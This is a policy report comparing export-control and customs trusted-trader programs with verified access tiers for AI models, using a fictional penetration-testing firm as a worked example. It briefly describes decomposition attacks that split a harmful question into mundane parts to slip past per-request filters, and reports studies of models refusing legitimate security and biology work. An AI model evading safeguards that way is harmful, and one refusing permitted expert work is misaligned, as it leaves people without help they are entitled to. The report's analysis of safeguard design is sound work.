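# Trusted-customer programs as models for verified access to AI

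## What is a trusted-customer program, and why would an AI developer want one?

In a trusted-customer program, a regulator or supplier approves certain customers in advance and then gives them lighter checks or wider access than everyone else gets. Such programs have long existed in trades where some goods are dangerous, and the privileges they grant range from faster processing to permission to trade at all. In export control, the US Commerce Department approves certain foreign buyers as validated end-users. Any exporter may then ship them agreed items without applying for a licence for each order, according to the department's archived page *Validated End-User Program*. In customs, the Customs Trade Partnership Against Terrorism (CTPAT) offers companies fewer cargo inspections or faster processing if they volunteer for extra security requirements, according to *Supply Chain Security* (2026),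 a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. In drug regulation, the rules in eCFR's *Registration of Manufacturers, Distributors, and Dispensers of Controlled Substances* forbid most businesses to make, distribute or dispense a controlled drug until the government has registered them.

By 2026 AI developers were running trusted-customer programs of their own. Anthropic sells one model under two names, as its *Made with Fable 5.1* explains. Claude Fable 5.1 is the general tier, which anyone can buy and which has the standard safeguards. Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model with more permissive safeguards, sold as a verified tier open only to vetted people and organisations in cybersecurity and the life sciences.

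### The dual-use refusal problem

A developer with only one tier of access has to decide what the model should answer request by request, and in some fields the request does not contain enough information to decide. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher needs to know this, but so does someone who wants to alter a virus to evade the immune system. The same problem arises in security. The question "how does this persistence mechanism work?" is about how an intruder keeps access to a machine, and both the intruder and the person cleaning up afterwards have reason to ask it. Knowledge of this kind is dual-use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful ends.

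In biology, the overlap extends to laboratory work. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) notes that makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on the toxic components of snake venom.

Letting users explain themselves, the obvious remedy, may make models more likely to refuse. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), the source of the security question above, tested three models on 2,390 prompts that student teams had written while defending live systems in a sanctioned US competition, so every request was legitimate. Overall, the models refused 12.2% of the prompts, counting evasive or uselessly general answers as refusals. They refused 21.8% of the prompts in which the student stated some authorization, such as being on the defending team, and 11.6%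 of the others. The two groups of prompts may differ in other ways, but when the researchers removed the stated authorization from the first group and ran the same tasks again, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%.

The models date from 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3), so the percentages are no guide to current products, but the underlying problem remains. Attackers also claim to be security researchers, and because anyone can make that claim, a model that gave it much weight would be easy to fool. Better training cannot fix this, because the model can't verify the claim from the conversation alone.

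That leaves the developer choosing between two kinds of error. If the model refuses often, it turns away legitimate experts, mostly in the work where they need help. Campbell and colleagues found refusal rates of 43.8% for system hardening (closing off weak points before an attack), 34.3% for malware analysis, and zero for reading logs. Newer models have the same problem. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a less capable model. An update in August 2026 cut those diversions by about 85%, but virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, and Anthropic acknowledged that professional biologists could not yet use the model for their research. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes what happened when two researchers asked models how saponin, a soap-like substance, breaks open human cells in clinical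 samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. An older Claude model answered, as did all four open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run. The expert who graded the answers scored the best open-weight model above the older Claude model. This was a single question, so it shows only that such refusals still happen.

Attackers benefit from a model that seldom refuses, and they don't need a clever trick to do so. Wybitul describes decomposition attacks, in which someone breaks a plainly harmful question into mundane ones and asks them separately. A filter that judges each question on its own will let them all through.

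*Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, a paper from the biosecurity group SecureBio, gives some reason to think that complaints about refusals overstate the harm to science. SecureBio had specialists write 542 prompts and ran them on 52 models. Almost every model answered almost all of the 144 harmless prompts, and even the worst answered 75%. The rest were of two kinds: 249 prompts that a model should refuse to anyone, and 149 about dual-use research that it should refuse to the public but answer for verified researchers. A model that treats all users the same will respond wrongly to one of those two groups on each of the 149 prompts. The case for a verified tier rests more on these prompts than on refusals of ordinary biology.

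Open-weight models limit what any such tier can achieve. In SecureBio's tests, the best open-weight model refused fewer than half of the dangerous prompts, and SecureBio estimates that open-weight models are only about four months behind closed ones in capability. Restricting access to closed models therefore mainly controls access to capabilities that open-weight models don't yet have.

A rival approach keeps the single tier and tries to judge requests better. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes scoring each request on its technical substance and ignoring what the user says about intent. The scores cover how much the answer contributes to an offensive action, how risky that action is, how technically complex the request is, how much it helps defence, and how often legitimate users are likely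 to ask it. This should prevent many needless refusals, and a developer with a verified tier would want it anyway, to decide which requests need verification. But it cannot distinguish between two people who send the same request. Anthropic faces this limit with exploit development and penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system). It classes both as "high-risk dual use", where legitimate and harmful uses differ in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. Anthropic said it expected to block that class in Fable 5 until it had better controls to limit access to "known good actors".

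### Checking the customer once

In a customer check, an authority examines the buyer once, more thoroughly than it would examine each shipment, sale or request in a transaction check. The result applies to everything that buyer does until the approval expires or the authority withdraws it.

When a customer buys often, reviewing the customer takes less staff time than reviewing every request. If an application takes a member of staff two hours to review and a request takes two minutes, reviewing the application saves time once the customer makes more than sixty requests. But wrongly approving a customer, known as a false acceptance, lets through everything that customer does until someone notices, rather than a single shipment. Serious programs therefore keep checking customers after approving them.

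Customs agencies use these programs mainly to save inspectors' time. An AI developer already has software that can read every request that reaches a model, but it doesn't know who is asking, and a customer check supplies some of that information. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) similarly argues that risk depends on the user, the signals of trust around them and their level of access, as well as on the model. A verified tier can therefore keep its checks on individual requests but set them differently. Anthropic does this, and warns approved security customers that its filters will still block some permitted work.

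Wybitul makes the strongest argument for trying this. If a developer asks for verification only where the model would otherwise have refused, no legitimate user is worse off, since anyone who dislikes the process can accept the refusal they would have got anyway. Safety need not suffer either, as long as the checks keep out nearly all attackers. However, OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, the form on which organisations apply for its security program, states that the company does not expect its vetting to prevent all misuse. The argument also does not extend to stopping decomposition attacks, because a developer would then have to require verification for questions that the model now answers freely, which would leave honest users worse off.

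### The five parts, and one small firm

Any trusted-customer program has five parts:

1. Pre-clearance, the review of a customer before any particular purchase, shipment or request.
2. The privilege that approval brings.
3. Standing conditions, the duties an approved customer must keep meeting.
4. Audit, by which the authority finds out whether the customer meets them.
5. Suspension and revocation, the temporary and the permanent withdrawal of approval.

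Larkfield Testing, a company invented for this example, is two years old and has nine employees. Regional hospitals pay it to break into their networks and report how it got in. It wants Claude's help writing exploits, which is not available in the general tier, so it applies under the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), as they stood in October.

To get pre-clearance, a bigger firm could cite an industry accreditation. Larkfield has none, so it must show a business registration at least one year old, public information about its services, two testers with certificates in offensive security, and either a recent client reference or a redacted report. Anthropic aims to decide in two weeks, though high demand has slowed reviews. If approved, Larkfield gets a model that will help with exploit development and authorised penetration testing. Some uses remain off limits to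 every customer, including denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data, and the biology safeguards do not change.

Meeting the standing conditions takes more work. Larkfield has to attest that it runs background checks, that its staff work on devices the company controls, and that they log in by a method that resists phishing. It may add only people on the team named in its application. The approval covers security work only on Larkfield's own systems, so it is of little use to a firm that works entirely on other people's systems. For client work, Larkfield needs a second approval. This lets its staff use Claude, but the hospitals may not prompt the model themselves and receive only finished reports that those staff have reviewed.

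Auditing members depends on records of what they do. By default Anthropic retains this data and requires that people be able to review the cases its software flags. Suppose one of Larkfield's testers turns the model on a network that belongs to no client. The records would show an attack on a hospital, just as they do when the tester is working for a client. Anthropic would need to know who Larkfield's clients are to tell the difference, but its published list of what to prepare for the second application doesn't include clients' names.

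At the last stage, Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Serving clients without the second approval is also grounds for removal. The consequences are lighter for smaller lapses, such as exceeding the limit on users (75 at this level). A firm that does so in Anthropic's developer console loses the access in every workspace until it is back under the limit.

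### What exactly gets approved

Larkfield needed two approvals because a program can approve four things: a person, an organisation, a site or a use. Approving a person establishes who they are and perhaps what training they have. Approving an organisation establishes that a real business or university is responsible for the account, though the developer still does not know which employee is using it. Rules for goods rely heavily on approving the site. Drug businesses need a separate registration for each principal location, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office in charge of export controls, requires validated end-users to keep what they receive at facilities they own or effectively control. For AI access, the closest equivalent to a site is an account or workspace, and Anthropic's approval of one of a company's accounts does not extend to its others.

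Use is the hardest of the four to approve because it hasn't happened yet. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, treats it as a separate policy to be written before anyone vets users. Under this approach, the developer first decides which purposes deserve access, then asks applicants to state their intended use, much as universities require scientists to submit protocols for dual-use research. OpenAI's biology program requires applicants to show their identity, affiliation and authority to apply, as well as a research purpose that fits their institution's mission. A program that checks only identity will approve an honest person at a sound institution even if nobody should assist their project.

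### Where AI access differs from goods

GAO's *U.S. Ports of Entry* (2026) reports that over 88,500 truck, rail and sea containers entered the United States each day in fiscal year 2024. In April 2026 OpenAI was expanding its security program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. If the program had 3,000 members who each sent thirty requests a day, it would handle more requests than the country's ports handle containers, and thirty is a low number for anyone who uses software to send requests. People can review only a small fraction of that traffic, so software has to do the first review of almost all of it.

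A developer also can't take back an answer once the model has given it. An inspector can visit a factory and see whether a machine is still there, but working exploit code can be copied to a hundred places within a minute, and revoking the customer's access doesn't delete the copies. Pre-clearance therefore matters more here than it does in customs. This also explains why Anthropic, in an earlier October version of its rules, listed the risk of diversion and who the work is ultimately for among its possible grounds for refusing an organisation.

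A verified account is also harder to monitor than a registered warehouse, which stays in one place. An employee can lend a password, and a program can hold the account's key and run overnight with nobody watching. Anthropic's rules reflect some concern about this. Its entry-level security tier accepts software keys only if they expire within seven days, and from December 15, 2026 it will not accept them at all. OpenAI warns that it may restrict its most permissive models on other companies' platforms because it knows less about the user and the purpose there. Customers are also easier to fake than warehouses, and Anthropic says that those who copy a model's abilities by collecting its answers in bulk often use thousands of fake accounts.

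## How does the Validated End-User program work, and how has it fared?

The Validated End-User (VEU) program lets exporters ship to approved foreign buyers without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) started it in 2007 with a short list of companies in China, and later added the Chinese plants of some of the world's largest chipmakers. At the end of 2025 the US government took those plants off the list without accusing any of them of breaking the rules. The program's rules are careful, and most of its trouble came from outside them, first from the Chinese government's control over inspections and then from a change in US policy.

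### How a buyer gets approved

The Bureau of Industry and Security's main rule for the program is *§ 748.15 Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)*. As it stood in November 2024, the rule allowed buyers in China and India to seek general approval, the original kind. A buyer can apply for itself, or a supplier can apply for it. The government can also nominate a buyer, which can decline. Applying carries little risk, because a rejected buyer can still receive goods under ordinary licences.

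CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748*, a reprint of the official requirements, lists the contents of the long application. The buyer describes its ownership, subsidiaries and joint ventures, and any business with government or military organisations. It lists every item it wants by export-control classification number, with the technical specifications, intended use and street address where it will use each one. It also explains how it will keep records. Finally, someone with the power to bind the company signs a statement accepting the program's conditions, including that US officials may visit the site to check compliance.

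The application then goes to the End-User Review Committee, which is chaired by the Department of Commerce and includes the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, plus other agencies where appropriate. The committee considers whether the buyer has a record of only appropriate uses, whether it has complied with US export controls, how it would prevent diversion (goods going to another user or a forbidden use), and which companies it deals with. It also considers the export controls of the buyer's own country and whether to inspect the site before deciding.

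CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748* requires a unanimous committee vote to approve a buyer or add an item to an existing approval, but only a majority to remove either. A single department can therefore block an approval but not a removal, although any agency that disagrees with the result can take it to a more senior committee. The stricter rule for approvals makes sense if wrongly approving a buyer does more damage than wrongly refusing one, and the availability of ordinary licences reduces the harm of a wrongful refusal. The committee has 30 days to decide once all its agencies have the complete application, not counting time spent waiting for the applicant to supply more information.

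### What the approval allows, and what it demands

Each approval covers a named company, named items and named sites. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's list as of February 2025, the entry for the Chinese arm of the chip designer Advanced Micro Devices consists largely of item codes, some with further limits. For example, the subsidiary may receive one category of technology only to develop and produce integrated circuits for commercial applications. Buyers cannot use the program to get items that the United States controls for missile technology or crime control reasons, and a company's approval for one country does not apply in another.

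Chinese buyers may use the goods only for civil purposes, whereas Indian buyers may also use them for military ones. Neither may use them for activities that US export rules prohibit separately, such as work on weapons of mass destruction. Buyers can use up the goods in production at their own sites but need permission from BIS to pass them on.

The process is short for a supplier. Suppose a US toolmaker wants to send a replacement part to an approved plant. The toolmaker checks that the plant, the address and the part's classification number are all on the list. Before its first shipment, it gets the plant to certify in writing how it will use the goods. It then ships without waiting for permission and keeps the paperwork. It also tells the plant in writing which items came under the program, because the plant has to know which of its machines carry conditions.

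The government receives little information about these shipments as they happen. A buyer with general approval files no regular reports. Only companies that reexport to it, meaning they send it US-controlled goods from a third country, file annual reports on quantities and values. The buyer must tell BIS promptly if anything material in its application changes. BIS also reviews records periodically and can ask to see them on site. But eWeek's *GAO Seeks Suspension of High-Tech Export Program* noted that, unlike licensed shipments, shipments under the program required no check after delivery. According to the US-China Business Council's *The Struggles of Shipping Dual-Use Goods to China*, the approval also did not expire or need renewing.

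After BIS approved a buyer, the agency depended mostly on records that the buyer and its suppliers kept, and on its own ability to inspect sites in person.

### Whose consent an inspection needs

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created the program in June 2007, in *Revisions and Clarification of Export and Reexport Controls*, and announced the first five approved companies that October. According to Iran Watch's *In China We Trust?*, the Commerce Department selected companies that it considered exclusively civilian and trusted to keep militarily useful goods in peaceful use.

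Within four months, that judgment was in question. Export Law Blog's *Two of Five BIS Validated End Users Linked to Chinese Military* (2008) reported that two of the five companies had ties to the Chinese military and that a US lawmaker had asked how this had happened. Such corporate ties bear directly on the one quality for which the government had picked these companies, though they do not prove that any machine ended up with the military.

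The ability to inspect was supposed to make up for mistakes of this kind, but it proved unreliable. Every approved company had agreed in writing to let US officials in. However, a company in China cannot authorize US officials to investigate on Chinese soil, and the Chinese Ministry of Commerce severely restricted foreign governments from conducting export-control interviews and investigations without its permission, as FreightWaves' *GAO calls on Commerce to suspend VEU program* reported.

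In 2008, *Export Controls*, a report by the congressional auditors at GAO, recommended that the Commerce Department suspend the program in China until it had an agreement with the Chinese government on inspecting VEU sites and procedures for doing so. The department disagreed, replying that it could use a classified 2004 agreement on visits to check licensed goods, and that it already had procedures. GAO pointed out that the procedures were still drafts that other agencies had not cleared.

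The 2004 agreement also brought back some of the paperwork that VEU approval was meant to spare buyers. It applied to shipments for which the buyer had obtained an End-User Statement, which the VEU program did not require, so an approved buyer had to obtain one anyway to remain open to inspection.

It is harder to say how bad the access problem was in practice. Burns (2008), a lawyer who wrote for Export Law Blog, recalled that China had interfered with checks on licensed goods even before the program existed. BIS disputed the press coverage, saying that it had been able to visit sites in China and was only trying to formalise the procedures for future visits, but conceded that it might suspend the program if it could not do so.

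The two governments reached an agreement in January 2009, about fifteen months after the program began accepting buyers, and Commerce officials told GAO that they had begun inspecting approved facilities. The agreement is classified, so outsiders cannot tell how much notice inspectors must give, who accompanies them or what they may ask to see, details that largely determine whether a visit would catch anyone breaking the rules.

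### From chip plants to data centres

For its first seventeen years, the program covered goods that buyers used themselves. In October 2024 BIS added a second kind of approval for data centres, which by then were buying large numbers of advanced AI chips. The aim was to make exports quick and reliable for trusted buyers whom the government had approved in advance (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024). Operators could apply for sites in any country where these chips needed a licence, except those under a US arms embargo, such as China.

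Data centres are harder to monitor than factories because customers use the chips remotely, renting computing power over the internet. An inspector can confirm that every chip is still in its rack without learning who is using it. The new rules therefore required approved data centre operators, unlike chip plants with general approval, to report to BIS twice a year. Each report had to include an inventory of the items received, with dates and recipients, an account of how the operator was using its computing power, and a list of its current customers with a description of what each was doing.

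Applicants also had to disclose far more about security:

- physical protection and round-the-clock monitoring at each site
- which employees could enter the building or log in, and how the operator vetted them
- plans for cybersecurity, for logging activity and for investigating incidents
- how tenants' identities and access would be managed, if the applicant was a cloud provider
- how the operator would keep certain Chinese-made equipment out of its supply chain

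If the committee approved, BIS would send a letter listing the permitted items and any conditions. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that these conditions could include new security measures or a requirement to block access for people working for certain organisations and countries. BIS, evidently having learned from 2008, also raised the possibility of assurances from the host government.

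Three months later, in January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration reworked the scheme as part of its AI diffusion rule, a broad set of controls on where advanced chips could go. The rule split data-centre approval into a universal and a national version. *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76*, a notice from the US Census Bureau, explains that the national version was open to data-centre operators in most countries not under an arms embargo, provided they owned their computing capacity. It was valid for a specific country, and applicants had to show how they could verify that the chips had stayed there. One method in the rules is to time a signal between the chips and a secure server nearby. Because signals cannot travel faster than light, a quick enough reply shows that the chips are close to the server. National applicants also had to list current and potential customers, unless the law prevented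 it.

CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* lists what reviewers would look for in both versions, starting with a credible plan or a proven record on security, export compliance and respect for human rights. Accepting a plan matters because requiring a record would have excluded operators building their first large data centre.

### The 2025 revocations

Meanwhile, the chip plants' approvals had become much more valuable. In 2022 the United States began to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment to advanced factories in China, including foreign-owned ones. Samsung and SK hynix, the two big South Korean memory-chip makers, already had VEU approvals, which the Bureau of Industry and Security updated in October 2023 (*Existing Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China*, 2023). The update let SK hynix bring US equipment into its Chinese plants indefinitely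 (Nam, *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion*, 2026). TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, received similar status for its plant in Nanjing.

Approval had originally saved buyers from having to get licences. Now it also exempted a few foreign companies from restrictions that applied to their competitors, which made it a political target.

On August 29, 2025, the Trump administration announced it was ending the arrangement. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025), published on September 2, removed three entries from the list: Samsung's Chinese subsidiary, SK hynix's, and a Dalian plant still listed under Intel's name, though SK hynix had bought it. The change took effect on December 31, which gave the companies 120 days to apply for licences. TSMC learned separately that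 it would lose its status on the same date. The government had never published TSMC's approval in the Federal Register, the official record of US regulations, so there was no entry to delete, according to *U.S. pulls TSMC's waiver for China shipments of chip supplies* (Hawkins and Lee, 2025).

Nothing in the government's account suggests that the companies had done anything wrong. The revocation rule records only that the review committee had decided to remove them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025), called the program a "Biden-era loophole" and said it put US companies at a disadvantage, since no US-owned chip plant in China had the same privilege. The program dates from 2007, under George W. Bush, and the Biden administration expanded it. The bureau also promised licences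 to keep the existing plants running, but not to expand them or upgrade their technology. A government that suspected these plants of diverting equipment would be unlikely to promise to keep supplying them. The government had changed its policy on how far foreign-owned factories in China should be allowed to grow.

BIS estimated that the removals would produce 1,000 extra licence applications a year and add 495 hours of work. That is about half an hour per application, the time it takes to fill in the form. The estimate excludes the time officials spend reviewing applications and the time plants spend waiting for an answer. Hawkins and Lee reported that officials already had many licence requests to handle and were looking for ways to reduce the load.

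### Annual licences and the Dalian dispute

The government's solution looks much like the program it had just closed to these plants. At the end of December 2025 it gave TSMC a one-year licence under which suppliers could ship controlled items to Nanjing "without the need for individual vendor licenses", according to a company statement quoted in *US Grants TSMC License for Chipmaking Tool Exports to China* (Cao, 2025). Business Recorder reported that Samsung and SK hynix received similar licences. If those work the same way, most of the thousand applications will be unnecessary.

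Little has changed for suppliers, which can still ship to an approved plant without seeking permission for each order. The plant's owner is worse off because the licence limits quantities, does not cover upgrades or expansion, and expires after a year. In early November 2026, SK hynix was still negotiating its permits for 2027.

The limit on expansion has caused the most trouble. SK hynix wants to install US equipment in an empty cleanroom at its second Dalian plant and argues that this is not an expansion because the building already exists. US officials appear to disagree. AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026), a Reuters report, describes nearly ten meetings between the Commerce Department and Solidigm, SK hynix's US subsidiary, after late August. The company drafted several versions of its application, and the department neither approved nor formally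 denied it.

Solidigm had planned to spend about $45 billion on two plants in New York State, partly with money from a larger Dalian operation. On December 4, 2026, it emerged that the company had dropped the New York plan, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (2026). The additional Dalian licences had still not been granted. The licensing dispute was one cause, and one of the newspaper's sources also mentioned a slowdown in the memory-chip market, where prices had fallen in November.

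Lee (2026), in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*, sees a conflict between two American aims in the episode. The United States wants South Korean chipmakers to build factories on its soil, but it also wants to stop them from improving their factories in China, which would help pay for the new ones. This is a fair criticism of the policy, though not necessarily of the decision to revoke the approval, because a government that had decided against further expansion in China could not have kept an approval that allowed it.

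### The program in late 2026

The program still formally exists. eCFR's *Applications (Classification, Advisory, and License) and Documentation*, the official contents page for this part of the regulations, listed the main VEU rule and all its supplements in July 2026. The 2025 revocation rule deleted only three entries and kept others, including the one for Advanced Micro Devices. But the program has lost its most important members, since according to BIS no foreign-owned chip plant in China has the status any longer.

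The data-centre part of the program is changing. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026) reports that a rule effective November 19, 2026, formally repealed the AI diffusion rule. The universal and national approvals came from the diffusion rule and should disappear with it. The repeal need not affect the original data-centre approval, which is older.

The November rule also bases trust on who owns the buyer. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes new licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk of diversion. Buyers whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in the United States can qualify for an exemption if the exporter reports the transaction. This takes much less work than a review committee, since nobody has to read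 a security plan. However, the government learns much less about the buyer, and a Malaysian operator cannot qualify no matter how well run it is.

The same rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. Like the customer reports of 2024, it covers the users of the chips as well as the chips themselves.

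### Was it worth having?

The strongest argument for the program is that it let approved chip plants order spare parts and chemicals from abroad without the risk that a licence would arrive too late. Plants need these supplies constantly, and a late delivery can hold up production. When TSMC lost its approved status, Taiwan's economics ministry said predictability would suffer.

The program also made good use of licensing staff, despite its small membership. It started with five companies, and in 2008 only three were approved to receive semiconductor equipment and materials. But each member generated a lot of paperwork. BIS expected that removing just three entries would lead to 1,000 licence applications a year. A program like this can save a lot of work with very few members, as long as they are the busiest buyers. It does little for smaller buyers, which would have to go through the same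 long application to avoid a handful of licences.

But the government could no longer see individual shipments, and it relied on inspections that required China's permission. Even with inspections, diversion is hard to detect. Inspectors can count machines, but approvals may also cover software and technical knowledge, which an employee can copy without removing any equipment. The public record of the 2025 revocations contains no finding that an approved chip plant diverted anything. This is only weak evidence that none did, because the terms of the inspections are secret and the government has had little reason to publicize its mistakes.

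The vetting seems to have held up better than the promise of open-ended approval. Companies made long-term plans around approvals with no expiry date, but a majority of the committee could end them at any time, and in 2025 the companies had four months to adjust. The annual licence is worse for the plants in almost every respect, except that its holder knows when it will expire.

### What carries over to AI access

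The program's most useful feature to copy is the narrowness of each approval. A VEU entry specifies items, a site and permitted uses, and the committee can remove one item while leaving the rest. An AI developer could write its approvals the same way. For Larkfield, the small security-testing firm, an approval might cover help with exploit development but not virology, in one workspace, for authorised client tests. If the developer had approved the wrong firm, the damage would be limited to what the entry covered. If it grew worried about one kind of help, it could withdraw that and leave the rest in place.

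The site is the weakest part of the comparison, since people can log in to a workspace from anywhere. The data-centre rules are a better model here than the factory rules because they are designed for equipment that stays in place while its users change, and they require the operator to identify those users. A developer could ask the same of any approved company that builds a product on the developer's model and resells access.

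A buyer that fails to get VEU status can still apply for a licence for a single order, an option with no obvious counterpart in AI. A researcher who fails to get into a verified tier usually goes back to the general tier, where the model refuses the same requests as before. A developer could approve individual projects for people who don't qualify for standing access, though it would need staff to review the proposals.

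The program's signed agreement to inspections is also worth copying. Buyers accept inspections as a condition of approval, when they have every reason to agree, so the government does not have to negotiate access after something has gone wrong. An AI developer can likewise require applicants to agree in advance to let it keep and review records of their activity, and to provide evidence that a piece of work was authorised.

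But an applicant can consent only on its own behalf, as the Commerce Department found in China. Larkfield may be willing to show the developer its contract with a hospital, but the contract may forbid it to disclose the hospital's name. If the developer learns this only while investigating a suspicious attack on the hospital's network, Larkfield's consent will be of little help. The developer would need to make it a condition of access that Larkfield get the hospital's permission before the work begins.

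## What have audits of trusted-trader programs in customs found?

Customs agencies run trusted-customer programs with thousands of members, and much more of these programs' record is public than of the VEU program's. US and European auditors have examined the customs programs repeatedly, and their main complaints concern what happens after members are approved. Neither US nor EU authorities could show that membership makes cargo safer, and US officials fully investigated very few of the incidents involving members.

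### The authorized economic operator

The World Customs Organization, an intergovernmental body, sets the international standards for these programs in its SAFE Framework. A company that proves its reliability to customs becomes an authorized economic operator (AEO), which lets officers concentrate on traders they know less about. Moving goods from factory to importer involves many companies, including freight forwarders, warehouses, carriers and customs brokers. The more of these companies customs has approved, the fewer weak points there should be along the route.

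The EU's program started in 2008 with 512 approved operators and had 18,210 by 2022, according to the European Court of Auditors' *Opérateurs économiques agréés* (2023). In 2020, these companies were involved in 74% of the EU's imports and 83% of its exports.

To qualify, a company must be established in the EU, have a clean customs and tax record, keep proper accounts of its goods and be financially sound. It can then apply for one or both of two types of approval. One gives easier access to simplified customs procedures and requires staff with practical experience or professional qualifications. The other covers security and requires safe premises and working practices. National customs officers audit the applicant before deciding, normally within 120 days.

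Approved companies should get fewer inspections of their goods and documents. When customs does pick one of their shipments, the company should get advance warning and have that shipment inspected ahead of others. It can also ask for the inspection to take place somewhere convenient, such as its own warehouse.

### CTPAT's three levels

CTPAT, the US counterpart, began in November 2001, after the September 11 attacks, when officials feared that terrorists might hide a weapon in a shipping container. By August 2025 it had almost 11,000 members. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) ran it with 157 staff, about one for every 70 members.

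Members must meet minimum security criteria, for example by screening new employees, controlling the seals on containers and vetting their business partners. GAO describes three levels of membership:

- Certified members have passed a review of their paperwork and receive benefits conditionally.
- Validated members have also had a visit from a CBP specialist, who found that they met the criteria.
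- Exceeding members have passed validation and go beyond the minimum.

A computer system uses a set of rules to give every arriving shipment a risk score, and shipments with high scores are more likely to be inspected. As a member moves up the levels, CBP may reduce its shipments' scores further. Membership makes inspection less likely, but officers may still examine any shipment.

### Benefits before verification

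GAO's *Cargo Security* (2005) found that CBP at first granted CTPAT benefits to companies as soon as they applied, before anyone had reviewed their security. In February 2004, CBP began requiring staff to review an applicant's security profile, the company's own summary of its precautions, before granting benefits. For importers, staff also had to search customs and intelligence records for past violations.

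CBP could not tell from either step whether a company did what its profile described. It could check this only through the later validation visit, and by November 2004 it had validated 409 companies, about 10% of its certified members. CBP had planned to validate every member within three years, but membership had grown from about 1,700 at the start of 2003 to more than 7,300, and CBP had hired only 40 specialists.

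The visits were not rigorous. CBP and the company agreed in advance which precautions to examine and which sites to visit. CBP had no written standard for what a validation had to cover, and it discouraged specialists from using checklists because it did not want to appear to be conducting an audit. To validate a major retailer that imported the vast majority of its goods from Asia, one team visited facilities in Central America.

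CBP objected that the program was a voluntary partnership and that members' cargo still faced other layers of screening. GAO replied that CBP was giving these companies a security benefit and had to make sure they deserved it. GAO had the better argument, because voluntary membership doesn't reduce the danger if a company doesn't take the precautions it claims to, and the other layers include the inspections that membership makes less likely.

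A 2006 law tightened the rules by requiring CBP to validate new members within a year of certification, where practicable, and again at least every four years. Defense Daily's *GAO Sees Improvements In Trade Security Program, Continuing Challenges* reports that GAO, in a follow-up review, credited CBP with better policies on granting benefits but found that it could not yet verify whether members met the minimum standards. New members still receive some benefits before anyone visits them, though the law now limits how long that should last.

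By 2017 the main problem was inaccurate data. GAO reported that an update to CBP's member database in August 2015 had wrongly changed the dates of some companies' certifications and security profiles, which made it harder to tell who was due for a validation visit. Field offices used their own lists to keep validations on schedule, but each had its own method. CBP also couldn't tell whether members were getting the lighter treatment it had promised, because the figures it had collected since 2012 on inspections and delays were unreliable.

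CBP fixed both problems, although the second took two years. It gave all field offices a single procedure in 2017, and by March 2019 its staff had corrected the accounts of members whose status was wrong in the system.

### What GAO counted in 2026

For its January 2026 report, GAO used two sets of CBP records covering fiscal years 2020 through 2024. The first, a database of everything CBP seizes, contained about 215,000 security incidents in the cargo supply chain, two-thirds of them involving counterfeit goods or drugs. The second was a spreadsheet of incidents involving CTPAT members. Headquarters staff search the seizure records every day and enter any such incidents in the spreadsheet by hand.

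The spreadsheet linked 480 members, about 4% of the total, to roughly 2,200 of the 215,000 incidents, or about 1%. Almost half of the members' incidents involved drugs.

Two-thirds of the 480 companies had only one incident. The other 160 accounted for about 87% of the entries, an average of 14 each, so CBP could have addressed most of the problem by concentrating on them.

A company can have an incident without being at fault. Customs brokers, the largest group among the 480, mostly handle paperwork. Air and sea carriers, which made up 61% of the entries, transport other people's goods, so an airline can follow every rule and still carry drugs in a customer's parcel.

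GAO considered the data good enough only for approximate numbers. The spreadsheet leaves out incidents that field offices discovered or members reported, and CBP could not say how many there were. It also sometimes overcounts incidents by listing them once for each member involved. Staff had not described the goods in 39% of the entries.

Comparisons over time are also unreliable. Incidents involving members rose fourfold between fiscal 2023 and 2024, but CBP said that around that time it had started recording small trademark violations and seizures of the chemicals used to make fentanyl.

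### After an incident

Under CBP's guidance, staff were supposed to carry out a post-incident analysis every time a member was involved in an incident, to establish what had happened, decide which company was at fault and choose a penalty. In five years they completed 35 of these analyses, fewer than 2 for every 100 incidents.

Officials told GAO that the guidance was out of date. In practice, they said, staff asked the company for information and did a full analysis only if the program's leaders told them to. Some selection makes sense, since a few fake handbags in an aircraft's hold probably don't justify a full analysis, but CBP had no written criteria for deciding which incidents to analyze fully. GAO examined the files of five members and found eight incidents that staff had chosen not to investigate and for which they had recorded no reason.

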